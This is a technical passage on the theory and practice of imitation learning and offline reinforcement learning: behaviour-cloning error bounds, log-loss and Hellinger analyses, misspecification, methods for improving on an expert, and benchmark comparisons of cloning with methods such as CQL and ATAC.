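In all these bounds, ε is the loss on the regularized objective. In the two-action example, even the regularized optimum chooses the worse action almost half the time and loses about 0.005 in reward. Reducing this bias to ε generally requires an η of order 1/ε, which turns η/ε back into 1/ε². The lower bounds of Zhao and colleagues confirm that the slow rate returns when regularization is weak.

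If the expert never takes some actions, reverse KL is infinite for any policy that takes one of them, but forward KL stays finite, so the optimum under forward KL regularization may depend on rewards the data do not show. Zhao and colleagues assume that the data policy gives every action a positive probability, though their bounds do not depend on how small it is. When this assumption fails, they restrict the learner to the actions that the data policy can take.

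## Copying the expert's actions when no rewards are recorded

Imitating the expert requires only the recorded states and actions, not rewards. Behaviour cloning turns the dataset into a classification problem, with states as inputs and the expert's actions as labels. The learner picks the policy in a class Π that best fits the labels, as measured by the number of wrong actions, the total log loss −log π(a | s), or the squared error for continuous actions such as steering angles.

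Supervised learning theory bounds how often the learned policy disagrees with the expert in states that the expert visits. Bounding the lost return is harder because a wrong action also changes which states come next.

### How one mistake can cost a whole episode

Suppose the expert is deterministic. Let p be the probability that the learned policy π̂ picks a different action, averaged over the H steps and over the states that the expert visits. By the performance difference lemma, the lost return is the sum over steps of the average difference Qₕ^π̂(s,a) − Vₕ^π̂(s) over the expert's state-action pairs. Q-values lie between 0 and H, so each difference is at most H times the probability that π̂ disagrees with the expert in state s. These probabilities add up to Hp over an episode, which gives

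J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) ≤ H²p.

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, traced this quadratic growth to a violation of the supervised learning assumption that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training inputs. The assumption fails because a policy's own actions determine the states it faces later.

On the three-step road, the loss equals the bound when the learner makes all its mistakes at the first step. A learner that swerves with probability 0.3 at the first step and then copies the expert has p = 0.1 and loses 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 = H²p. The earlier policy, which swerves with probability 0.1 at every step, has the same p but loses only 0.561 because some of its mistakes come late. Janson (2024), in *Imitation Learning & Behavioral Cloning*, gives a three-state version in which the first step gives no reward and the loss is pH(H−1). With H = 100 and p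 = 0.001, the learner agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time and still loses 9.9 out of 99. With the same p and H = 1,000, it makes the fatal mistake in every episode and loses all the reward.

The ditch example looks extreme because no policy can leave the ditch, while a real driver who drifts can usually steer back. *On the Value of Interaction and Function Approximation in Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021) studies problems where one wrong action lowers the total reward by at most μ if the expert takes over afterwards. With S states, a learner that can practise and ask the expert for the right action falls short of the expert by only about μSH/n after n episodes. An offline learner can still fall short by on the order of SH²/n, even with μ = 1. In the paper's hard example, the bad state has at least H actions and only one of them leads back. The expert never visits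 that state, so the learner has to guess, and a random guess is right with probability at most 1/H at each step.

### How many demonstrations a linear expert needs

To bound p, the learner needs an assumption that connects the expert's actions in recorded states to its actions elsewhere. Rajaraman and colleagues assume a linear expert, which means that for each step h there is an unknown vector θₕ with

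πₕᴱ(s) = the action a with the largest φₕ(s,a)ᵀθₕ.

This is policy realizability for the class of linear classifiers. The scores φᵀθ only have to rank the expert's action first and need not equal any Q-value. An optimal expert satisfies this condition whenever Q⋆ is linear and no two actions tie. A linear Q⋆ without ties is therefore enough for a learner that copies an optimal expert, although it is not enough for one that has to find a good policy from separate transitions with rewards.

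Suppose an expert driver brakes when the distance x to the next car is below 0.4, and x is uniform between 0 and 1. The features (1, −x) for braking and (0, 0) for not braking make this expert linear, with θ = (0.4, 1). Among 1,000 recorded states, the nearest ones on either side of 0.4 are typically about 0.001 away. Any threshold between them matches every recorded action and is wrong in at most about 0.2% of states. Quadrupling the data cuts this bound to about 0.05%, so the error falls like 1/n, where n is the number of recorded states.

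With d features, Rajaraman and colleagues use a classification algorithm by Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz whose error is of order d/n, up to logarithms. Training one classifier per step and multiplying by H² gives

J(πᴱ) − J(π̂) of order H²d/n,

so a loss of ε takes about H²d/ε demonstrations. For d = H = 10, a loss of 1 takes about 1,000 demonstrations, ignoring constants and logarithms. The bound for pessimistic value iteration needs ten million, though it also covers mixed data and comparison policies other than the expert.

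If the expert uses the same θ at every step, the loss drops to order Hd/n. The learner then treats a whole episode as one example, with the sequence of states as input and the sequence of actions as label. The classifier has only d coefficients, so the probability of any mistake in an episode is of order d/n, and mistakes reduce the episode's return by at most H. Separate vectors θₕ are equivalent to one shared vector with dH coefficients, which raises the probability of a mistake to order dH/n and the loss to order H²d/n. For d = 10, H = 100 and n = 10,000, the loss is of order 0.1 with a shared vector and 10 with separate ones, and the maximum possible loss is 100.

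A learner that knows the transition probabilities, for example from an accurate simulator, can improve the dependence on H without shared parameters. Rajaraman and colleagues identify the states where every θ that fits the data picks the same action. In the braking example, these are all the states outside the gap around 0.4. The learner simulates the expert in these states and relies on the recorded episodes elsewhere. If the method's error rate for two actions and uniformly distributed features holds in general, as they conjecture, the loss is of order H^{3/2}d^{5/4}/n when rewards are linear. This is smaller than H²d/n when d is below H².

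### Maximum likelihood over whole episodes

Counting mistakes makes no sense for an expert that randomizes, because even a perfect copy would often pick a different action. The log loss handles this case. Log-loss cloning picks the policy in Π that maximizes

∑ᵢ ∑ₕ log πₕ(aₕⁱ | sₕⁱ)

over the n recorded episodes i. The probability of an episode under π is a product of π's action probabilities and the environment's transition probabilities. The transition probabilities do not depend on π, so they drop out of the maximization. The learner therefore finds the maximum-likelihood distribution over whole episodes without knowing how the environment works.

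Dylan Foster, Adam Block and Dipendra Misra used this fact in 2024 to remove a factor of the horizon from the analysis. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, restate their result in terms of the squared Hellinger distance between two distributions over episodes o,

D²(P,Q) = ∑ₒ ( √P(o) − √Q(o) )²,

which is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions that never produce the same episode. If Π is finite and contains the expert's policy, then with probability at least 1−δ,

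D²(P^π̂, Pᴱ) ≤ 2·log(|Π|/δ)/n.

To prove the bound, let π be a policy at squared distance D² from the expert. On an expert episode o, the square root of the likelihood ratio P^π(o)/Pᴱ(o) has mean 1 − D²/2, so its product over n independent episodes has mean at most exp(−nD²/2). By Markov's inequality, π therefore fits the data at least as well as the expert with probability at most exp(−nD²/2). A union bound over the |Π| policies shows that, with probability at least 1−δ, every policy farther from the expert than the bound fits the data worse than the expert.

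Let R be the largest possible total reward in an episode. The lost return is at most R·D for any expert and at most R·D² for a deterministic expert, so the bound on D² gives limits that shrink like 1/√n and 1/n respectively. For the deterministic case, let g be the probability that the learner takes all of the expert's actions along a given expert episode. Then D² is the average of 2 − 2√g, and the learner leaves the expert's path with probability equal to the average of 1 − g. This probability is at most D², because 1 − g is never larger than 2 − 2√g. On the road, the 10% swerver has g = 0.729 and D² = 0.29, so the bound R·D² is 0.88, against an actual loss of 0.561.

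A randomized expert is harder to copy because the learner has to estimate probabilities. If an expert chooses between two actions by a fair coin flip, the frequency of each action in 10,000 recordings is typically off by 0.005. A learner that copies these frequencies loses 0.005 in expected reward if the action recorded less often has reward 1 and the other has reward 0. If the expert is optimal, both actions must be equally good, so the error does not reduce the expected reward in a one-step problem.

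The horizon now enters only through R and log|Π|. For linear policies with a shared θ, which choose each action with probability proportional to exp(φᵀθ), the squared distance is of order d/n, up to logarithms. The log-likelihood is concave in θ, so gradient ascent maximizes it efficiently. If the reward can be as large as 1 at every step, R = H and a deterministic expert gives the Hd/n rate again. If the only reward is 1 for completing the task, R = 1 and the horizon disappears from the bound. The classical H²p bound is larger because p is an average over steps, so the bound must cover the case where every mistake falls in the first step of a different episode. D² instead bounds the share of episodes with any mistake. Foster, Block and Misra also found that log loss gives a better dependence on the horizon than squared or classification error, even when the class contains the expert.

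Suppose that total reward lies between 0 and 1 and that the state contains the full history, as in text generation. Rohatgi and colleagues note that the most expected reward the learner can lose relative to the expert, over all reward functions, then equals the total variation distance between their distributions over episodes. A learner that knows nothing about the reward must therefore match the expert's whole distribution over episodes to guarantee a small loss. If it knows that the rewards or Q-functions are linear in given features, it can match average feature vectors instead.

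### Why no concentrability coefficient appears

None of these bounds contains a density ratio or φᵀΣ⁻¹φ, because the comparison policy is the expert that generated the data. The average in the performance difference lemma is therefore already over the data distribution. Pessimistic learning has a fast rate at C* = 1 for the same reason.

A singular covariance is not a problem for copying the expert either. In the earlier steering example, the data do not determine the value coefficients, but a learner that searches policies of the form a = kx can recover k = −0.5 from a single recorded state with x ≠ 0.

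Features that the expert data do not cover affect the cloned policy's return only after a mistake takes it off the expert's path. If the expert never has a near-collision, the data do not constrain the coefficient of a near-collision feature, so the cloned policy's behaviour in a near-collision is arbitrary. This is why a mistake can lose reward for the rest of the episode.

### When the class does not contain the expert

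Policy realizability can fail even when the expert is perfectly consistent. A driver may react to an earlier event while the learner sees only the current frame, or a company may train a small language model to imitate a large one. In both cases, p stays above zero however many demonstrations the learner has, so the H²p bound does too.

*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) separates the cases by what happens as the data grows without limit. In the easy case, the policy class contains the expert, so the classification error falls to zero and errors no longer compound. According to the paper, the benchmarks in recent imitation papers all belonged to this case, so good scores on them are weak evidence that a method handles compounding errors.

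Rohatgi and colleagues measure the harm from a poor class by an approximation factor C_apx ≥ 1, defined through

D²(P^π̂, Pᴱ) ≤ C_apx · min over π in Π of D²(P^π, Pᴱ) + a term that vanishes as n grows.

If the best policy in the class has D² = 0.0001, the bound on the loss with unlimited data is 0.01·R when C_apx = 1 and 0.1·R when C_apx = 100.

Log-loss cloning can have an infinite factor. Suppose a policy matches the expert exactly, except that it gives probability zero to an action the expert takes once in 1,000 episodes. If the dataset contains that action even once, the policy's log loss is infinite, so log-loss cloning will choose any policy that gives every recorded action some probability over this one, however bad that policy is otherwise.

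The factor also grows with the horizon when no probability is close to zero. Suppose one episode in 1,000 takes place in fog, an episode has 100 steps, and the expert is deterministic. The class has two policies:

| | In clear weather | In fog | Episodes that leave the expert's path | Average extra log loss per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | copies the expert | flips a coin between two actions at every step | 0.1% | 0.069 |
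| Policy B | takes a wrong first action with probability 5% | copies the expert | 5% | 0.051 |

With enough data, log-loss cloning picks policy B, even though B leaves the expert's path 50 times as often as policy A. This happens because A's log loss in fog adds up over all 100 steps, although the episode is already lost after the first wrong action. With 10 steps, A's extra loss would be 0.007 and the learner would pick A.

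In general, Rohatgi and colleagues prove that C_apx is at most of order H·log W/δ if no policy in the class makes any expert action more than W times less likely than the expert does, where δ is the allowed probability of failure. The factor 1/δ arises because a small dataset can be unrepresentative. With 50 steps, the learner chooses A given enough data, but with only 100 episodes, a single foggy one is enough to make it choose B, and the chance of recording at least one is about 10%. They also prove that the factor H·log W remains even with unlimited data, whereas log-loss cloning can avoid the factor 1/δ only by accepting a slower statistical rate.

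### What better algorithms can and cannot repair

The horizon factor is not a limit on the information in the data. Rohatgi and colleagues adapt a method from statistics, the ρ-estimator, which picks the policy π that minimizes

max over π′ in Π of ∑ᵢ τ( P^π(oᵢ)/P^π′(oᵢ) ), with τ(x) = (1−√x)/(1+√x).

The transition probabilities cancel in the ratio, so the learner can compute it from action probabilities alone. Since τ lies between −1 and 1, a foggy episode changes the score by at most 1, however long it is. When A is compared with B, each foggy episode adds about 1 to A's score and each clear one subtracts 0.013. Clear episodes are 999 times as common, so the learner picks A. With this learner, C_apx is a constant for any policy class and any horizon, and the statistical term is of the same order as in the realizable case.

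The drawback is that the learner has to solve a nested minimization and maximization over products of H ratios, which is impractical for a large class but easy for a short list. Rohatgi and colleagues therefore run log-loss cloning on several separate parts of the data and use the ρ-estimator only to choose among the resulting policies, which removes the factor 1/δ. If the dataset also records the probability that the expert gave to each of its actions, as it can when one model imitates another, the learner can also remove W by mixing a small share of the expert's probability into its own before taking the logarithm, which keeps the log loss finite. Together, the two changes reduce C_apx to order H, up to logarithms.

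No method that fits one step at a time can do much better. Rohatgi and colleagues consider learners that know the expert's policy exactly but must fix their policy for each step before considering later steps. They give a problem where every such learner has C_apx of order H. However, the best policy in that problem has D² = 2^−H, so for 20 steps the floor rises from about 0.000001 to 0.00002. Nobody has shown that the same limit holds when the misfit is large enough to matter in practice.

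For linear features, the barrier is partly computational. Rohatgi and colleagues study autoregressive linear models, which are the shared-θ softmax policies above applied to text. The state is everything written so far, and an action is the next token. Improved log-loss cloning runs in polynomial time and has C_apx of order H when φᵀθ and the number of tokens are bounded. They prove that when d is at least H, even with only two tokens, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a C_apx of exp((log H)^{1−c}) for any c > 0. This bound grows faster than any power of log H, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a constant or logarithmic factor.

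The proof relies on a standard cryptographic assumption about learning parities with noise. The task is to find a hidden subset of bits from examples that give the subset's parity, with some answers flipped at random. Rohatgi and colleagues spread this weak signal over the H tokens of a sequence, so each token looks almost like a coin flip and only the whole sequence carries information. An algorithm that copied such an expert well enough would violate the assumption. The result holds even if the learner may output policies outside the linear class, but it does not apply to a learner given the expert's action probabilities. It also does not rule out a factor such as √H.

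When the vocabulary has two tokens, a learner can use more computing time to get better accuracy. It divides the sequence into blocks of K tokens and applies a relaxed ρ-estimator to each block, which gives a factor of order H/K. With H = 1,000 and K = 10, that is 100 instead of 1,000. The computing time is polynomial for any fixed K, but both the time and the number of demonstrations grow at least exponentially with K.

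Later work on misspecified classes has mostly given the learner more access to the environment or the expert. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that practise in the environment and start from states in the expert's distribution, so they do not have to explore from scratch. Viano and colleagues let the learner query the expert in the states the learner reaches, and need the class to contain only the expert's value function, not its policy. In tests with an expert network of width 64 and smaller learner networks, their method did better than both value-based imitation from fixed data and policy-based imitation with queries as the learner shrank. A learner with only a fixed dataset can neither practise in the environment nor query the expert, so it has to choose features rich enough to reproduce the expert's actions or accept the error floor.

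## When the learned policy can do better than the expert

A cloned policy approaches the expert's return, however low that return is. To do better, a learner must identify actions that are better than the expert's, using either recorded rewards or an assumption that replaces them. The data must also cover some policy with a higher return than the expert's.

### Two reward functions for the same demonstrations

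Suppose the data contain only states and actions, rewards lie between 0 and 1, and nothing is known about how good the expert is. For any reward function r, the function 1 − r then fits the data equally well. Every policy's returns under the two functions add up to H, so

J₁₋ᵣ(π̂) − J₁₋ᵣ(πᴱ) = −( Jᵣ(π̂) − Jᵣ(πᴱ) ).

Replacing the reward r with 1 − r turns any gain the learned policy has over the expert into an equal loss. In the road example, always keeping earns 0.561 more than the erratic driver under r. Under 1 − r, always keeping earns 0 and the erratic driver earns 0.561. A learner that doesn't observe rewards therefore can't guarantee doing better than the expert, even with unlimited demonstrations and a perfect simulator. Assuming that rewards are linear doesn't help if the features include a constant, because 1 − r is then linear too.

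One way to break the tie is to assume that the expert is a good policy plus random errors. The good policy can then be identified in simple cases, such as when errors are rarer than the right action in every state. But *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) argues that over long horizons, imitation from a fixed dataset is intractable when the expert is noisy. If the learner can query the noisy expert in the states the learner itself reaches, and the clean expert is deterministic, the loss against the clean expert need not grow with the horizon.

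### When the signs of the features are known

Another assumption that can replace rewards is knowing which features are good and which are bad. In 2007 Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of k known features, with unknown weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. Let μ(π) be the vector of discounted feature totals that policy π collects. Their learner looks for the policy that achieves

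v* = max over π of min over w of wᵀ( μ(π) − μ(πᴱ) ).

The worst weight vector puts all its weight on the feature where π does worst relative to the expert, so v* is the largest margin by which a policy can beat the expert on every feature at once. v* is never negative, and it is positive if some policy collects more of every feature than the expert does. The learned policy's return is at least the expert's return plus v* minus an error ε.

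The algorithm keeps a weight for each feature. In each round it computes the best policy for the current weights, then lowers the weights of the features on which that policy does well. It outputs a random choice among the policies from all rounds. With three features between −1 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, the theorem requires about 8,600 demonstrations and 4,450 rounds for 95% confidence, if the planning is exact.

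If the sign of a feature is unknown, the learner can include both the feature and its negative. Any gain on one is then a loss on the other, so v* is zero and the guarantee is again only parity with the expert, consistent with the two-reward argument.

Syed and Schapire tested the method in a three-lane highway simulator, with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. One expert drove at top speed and had 1.1 collisions per second. An earlier method by Abbeel and Ng, which matches the expert's feature totals, reproduced both the speed and the collisions. The new method drove just as fast with 0.5 collisions per second. Here v* is zero because no policy can exceed top speed, so the learned policy did better than its guarantee. A second expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The new method learned to drive at medium speed without doing either, and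 it learned the same behavior with no expert. The improvement in these cases came from the signs rather than the demonstrations.

The planning step requires the transition probabilities. If they are unknown, the learner can estimate them for the state-action pairs that the expert visits often and treat every other pair as leading to an artificial dead state. This early form of pessimism limits the learner to what the expert's data cover.

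### One guarantee against every policy

With recorded rewards, the bound for pessimistic value iteration holds for all comparison policies at once. It can be rearranged as

J(π̂) ≥ max over π of { J(π) − 2β ∑ₕ 𝔼_π[ √(φᵀΛₕ⁻¹φ) ] }.

If π is the expert, this bounds how much worse the learner can do than the expert. The learner is certain to improve on the expert whenever π's return exceeds the expert's by more than π's summed width.

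For the erratic driver's 1,000 episodes and β = 1, the always-keep policy has an advantage of 0.561 and a width term of 0.21, so the bound gives an improvement of at least 0.35. The advantage and the width term are equal at about 140 episodes. With fewer episodes, the learner may still improve on the driver, but the bound doesn't guarantee it.

A policy that improves on the expert need not appear in any single demonstration. If two recorded routes pass through the same state, the backup joins them, because it computes that state's value from the better of the two continuations. Shared features allow routes to be combined in this way even when they have no state in common.

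Suppose episodes start equally often at two entrances of a maze. From the first, the expert reaches cell x and turns left into a dead end. From the second, it reaches cell y and turns right to the exit, where the reward is 1, so the expert's average return is 0.5. Turning right at x would also lead to the exit, but no episode contains that move, so its density ratio is infinite. If the feature vector depends only on the turn, (1,0) for left and (0,1) for right, then φᵀΣ⁻¹φ is 2 for both turns in both cells. With 1,000 episodes and β = 1, turning right scores 0.95 and turning left scores 0. The learner therefore turns right in both cells and gets a return of 1, although half of its episodes follow a route that isn't in the data.

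This works because the two cells have the same consequences, as a linear MDP requires. In the hub example, where the features only represented every policy's returns, combining recorded states in the same way multiplied the error at every step.

### Cloning with weights

A more cautious kind of improvement stays with the expert's actions but imitates the good ones more often. Let Aᴱ(s,a) = Qᴱ(s,a) − Vᴱ(s) be the advantage of an action, meaning how much better it is than the expert's average in that state. In each state, consider the policy that maximizes

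∑ₐ π(a|s)Aᴱ(s,a) − τ·KL(π‖πᴱ),

where the temperature τ sets the price of departing from the expert. Define

π̃(a|s) = πᴱ(a|s)·exp( Aᴱ(s,a)/τ ) / Z(s),

with Z(s) chosen to make the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into τ·log Z(s) − τ·KL(π‖π̃), which is largest when π = π̃.

A learner can fit π̃ without the expert's action probabilities by running log-loss cloning on the recorded pairs, with each pair's loss multiplied by exp(Aᴱ/τ). *Advantage-Weighted Regression* (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) does this with two regressions, one for the state values and one for the policy. It estimates each recorded action's advantage as the return that followed it minus the fitted value of the state. The method leaves out Z(s), but *Exponentially Weighted Imitation Learning for Batched Historical Data* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2018) showed that this changes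 only how much each state counts in the fit.

On the road with exact advantages, one such step gives the following results:

| Temperature | Probability of keeping at step 3 | Return |
|---|---|---|
| erratic driver, no weighting | 0.900 | 2.44 |
| 10 | 0.909 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 0.961 | 2.91 |
| 0.1 | 1.000 | 3.00 |

The step can't make the policy worse if the advantages are exact. The objective is 0 for a policy that copies the expert, so the average advantage of π̃ is at least τ·KL(π̃‖πᴱ) in every state. By the performance difference lemma, J(π̃) ≥ J(πᴱ). Wang, Xiong and colleagues prove the same for any reweighting that increases with the advantage. The step also requires little of the data, because the only value function it needs is the expert's own and π̃ never takes an action that the expert never takes.

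A low temperature is risky when the advantages are estimated. Suppose one lucky recording has an estimated advantage of 2. At τ = 1 it counts as much as about 7 ordinary recordings, but at τ = 0.1 it counts as much as about 485 million. Peng and colleagues therefore cap the weights.

A low temperature also moves the policy away from the states in the data, which matters when the policy class can't represent π̃ exactly and has to fit some states better than others. The bound of Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtracts one term for the imperfect fit and another for the change in visited states. The bound can be loose even without fitting error. If the expert chooses with equal probability in every state between actions with advantages 0.1 and −0.1, and γ = 0.9, one step at τ = 1 gains 0.1, but the bound is −0.04. At τ = 10 the gain is 0.01 and the bound is 0.004. In their car-racing simulator test,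 total reward per episode rose from 2,710 with plain cloning to 9,492 at the lowest temperature they tried, so the test didn't reach the point where weaker regularization starts to hurt.

### Why one step may not be enough

The expert's advantages measure how good each action is if the expert takes over afterwards. Suppose a main road gives a reward of 0.5, and a shortcut leads to a junction where turning right gives 1 and turning left gives 0. The expert takes the shortcut 10% of the time and then turns right only 20% of the time, so its return is 0.47. Under the expert's policy, the shortcut is worth 0.2. After one step at τ = 0.1, the learner almost always turns right at the junction but rarely takes the shortcut, so the return rises only to 0.50. If the learner then evaluates its new policy, the shortcut is worth almost 1, and the return reaches 0.73 after two steps and 0.996 after three.

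The later steps need more coverage. The first step evaluates the expert, for which the density ratio is 1. The second evaluates a policy that turns right at the junction. The final policy turns right in every episode, while the expert did so in only 2% of the recorded episodes, so the density ratio is 50. In their main algorithm, Peng and colleagues collect new episodes with each updated policy, so the data change as the policy does. With a fixed dataset, every later step still uses the expert's data, and errors in the estimated values can accumulate as the policy moves away from those data.

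### Pessimism relative to the expert

Repeated improvement would be safer if its worst outcome were the expert's return. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, get this property by applying pessimism to the gain over the expert instead of to the return. Their method, ATAC, is a game between an actor, which proposes a policy π, and a critic, which picks the value function f that minimizes

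𝔼_D[ f(s,π) − f(s,a) ] + ω·𝔼_D[ (f − T^π f)² ].

The first term is π's predicted gain over the recorded actions, and the second measures how inconsistent f is with the recorded rewards and transitions. The weight ω ≥ 0 balances the two terms. The actor then chooses the policy with the largest predicted gain when each policy is evaluated with its own worst-case critic.

If the critic's class contains Q^π, the critic could choose it, which would make the second term zero and the first term (1−γ)(J(π) − J(πᴱ)), by the performance difference lemma. The critic's actual choice makes the sum no larger, so the predicted gain is at most the true gain. The expert's own policy has a predicted gain of zero for every f. So if the actor's class contains the expert's policy, the chosen policy has a predicted gain of at least zero, and its return is at least the expert's for every ω.

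At ω = 0 the critic does not use the rewards, and the method becomes imitation. With linear critics, the method matches the average features of the expert's actions. Without the data term, a critic that is pessimistic about the return itself would give an arbitrary policy.

With N samples, the learned policy's shortfall against the expert shrinks like 1/√N if ω grows no faster than √N, and it does not depend on a concentrability coefficient. Competing with a policy better than the expert requires Bellman completeness, data that cover that policy, and ω growing like N^{2/3}. The loss relative to that policy is then of order √C/N^{1/3}, so halving it takes eight times the data.

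Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a benchmark of recorded control data on which a reference expert scores 100. On one dataset for a simulated walker, the data policy scored 14.8, cloning 11.3 and ATAC 92.5. In one test on a simulated hopper, ATAC beat the data policy for values of ω from 0.01 to 10. Cheng and colleagues chose ω for each dataset by testing policies in the simulator, which a learner with only a fixed dataset can't do.

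The guarantee didn't carry over to human demonstrations. In a task where a robot hand turns a pen, the demonstrations scored 207.8 and ATAC scored 53.1, and no offline method in the comparison beat the demonstrator on any of the human datasets. The safety argument assumes that the actor's class contains the humans' policy, and Cheng and colleagues suspect that it did not.

### Cloning against offline reinforcement learning in 2022

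By 2022, published comparisons disagreed about whether offline reinforcement learning was worth the trouble on near-expert data. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, compared tabular bounds for problems in which an episode's total reward is at most 1, such as tasks that either succeed or fail. With N transitions and H = 1/(1−γ), the losses against the optimal policy, up to constants and logarithms, are

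(C*−1)H/2 + SH/N for cloning, and √(C*SH/N) + C*SH/N for pessimistic learning.

For S = H = 100 and a million transitions, cloning's bound on pure expert data (C* = 1) is 0.01, and the pessimistic method's is 0.11. At C* = 1.01, cloning's bound rises to 0.51, while the pessimistic method's is still 0.11. No method can improve on cloning in the worst case at C* = 1, because all the loss comes from states missing from the data.

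They then looked for conditions that favour reinforcement learning on nearly expert data. One is having few critical states, which are states where only a few actions are good enough. A robot arm, for example, can approach an object in many ways but must grip it precisely. Cloning uses data to copy the expert's exact choices everywhere, while a reinforcement learner can use rewards to find that many choices work. Their theorem covers a simplified case with every state-action pair in the data, and shows only that the reinforcement learner's loss is at most of the same order as cloning's.

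Noisy data can also help when they cover the optimal policy's path more broadly. The bound for this case grows like √H, compared with H for cloning, but the parameter choice used to derive it makes the bound larger than 1, the highest possible return. The support for noisy data therefore comes from the experiments.

The experiments compared cloning with conservative Q-learning (CQL), a neural-network method that pushes down the values of unrecorded actions. In three robot tasks with camera images and scripted experts, the success rates were:

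| Task | Cloning, expert data | CQL, expert data | CQL, noisy expert data |
|---|---|---|---|
| open and grasp | 33.2% | 51.9% | 92.4% |
| close, open and grasp | 17.4% | 49.7% | 90.3% |
| pick, place, open and grasp | 14.5% | 23.5% | 85.7% |

The datasets in each row are the same size, and the noisy ones include failed attempts. Kumar and colleagues tuned CQL without running extra episodes in the environment, while for cloning they reported the score of the best checkpoint. Without tuning, CQL reached only 22.8%, 20.0% and 12.3% on the expert data.

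The results on other expert data were closer. On human demonstrations for a robot hand, tuned CQL scored 78.1% against 71.0% for cloning at hammering, but 79.1% against 86.3% at opening a door. In a medium-sized maze, CQL scored 55.9% and cloning 53.2%. When the demonstrations began from more varied places, CQL scored 67.0% and cloning 55.2%. In a large maze, CQL never succeeded after training on the ordinary demonstrations, while cloning succeeded in 4.8% of attempts. With the more varied starting places, CQL succeeded in 5.1% of attempts and cloning in 1.3%. All figures are averages over three training runs.

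### Tests since 2025

Reinforcement learning's early advantage over cloning came partly from weak cloning methods. A standard cloned policy predicts one average action with Gaussian noise, which fails when demonstrators solve a task in several ways. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports D4RL results for cloning with diffusion and consistency models, which can represent several distinct actions. On one hopper dataset, plain cloning scored 52.9, the two richer policies scored 65.3 and 71.7, and a popular offline method that combines Q-learning with a cloning penalty scored 59.3. But the best method in that comparison, which learns a model of the environment, scored 95.4, so rewards still helped.

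*Proximal Action Replacement for Behavior Cloning Actor-Critic in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the cloning penalty caps performance when the recorded actions are poor. For example, if the best action is 1, the recorded action is 0, and the squared distances to both count equally, the learner settles at 0.5 however much data it has. *Adaptive Neighborhood-Constrained Q Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) keeps the exponential weights but replaces the recorded actions with improved ones nearby as the targets for imitation.

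Other methods first train a policy by cloning, then use a value function only to choose among the actions that policy proposes. *What Matters for Batch Online Reinforcement Learning in Robotics?* (2025) studies robots that gather new data between rounds of training. It found that training the policy separately from the value function clearly beat training the policy to maximize the values.

*MAC-v2* (Kwanyoung Park and Levine, 2026) takes this approach with camera images as input. Its learner draws M candidate action sequences from a cloned policy and executes the one with the highest estimated value. Any sequence is at most M times as likely to be executed as under the clone, so M acts as an inverse temperature. The learner estimates these values by simulating more than 100 steps ahead in a learned model.

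On Robomimic, a robot benchmark that consists mostly of expert demonstrations, theirs was the only reinforcement learning method that matched or beat cloning on every task tested. On a second such benchmark, LIBERO-10, it was only competitive with strong cloning methods. Its margins over other offline reinforcement learning methods were often far larger on general-purpose data. On one set of visual puzzles, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 22% for the next best method.

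Seohong Park and Levine (2026) observe in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* that large-scale robot control still relies mainly on behavioral cloning. They hypothesize that human demonstrations lie in a very narrow band around each route, which would mean the data cover few better policies. *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026) adds that offline reinforcement learning suits large datasets of mixed quality, whereas in robotics it is easier to curate successful demonstrations.

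The cloning baseline doesn't always improve with more data, though the bounds suggest it should. In simulated tasks with scripted, human-like experts, Seohong Park and Levine found that cloning from 50,000 episodes did slightly worse than cloning from 10,000 episodes drawn from the same distribution, and using models four times larger didn't remove the effect. The bounds assume that the learner finds the best-fitting policy in its class, which neural-network training may not do.

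*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends cloning as the first baseline in any offline study. If a more elaborate method can't beat it, the dataset may hold too little information for a reliable improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates.
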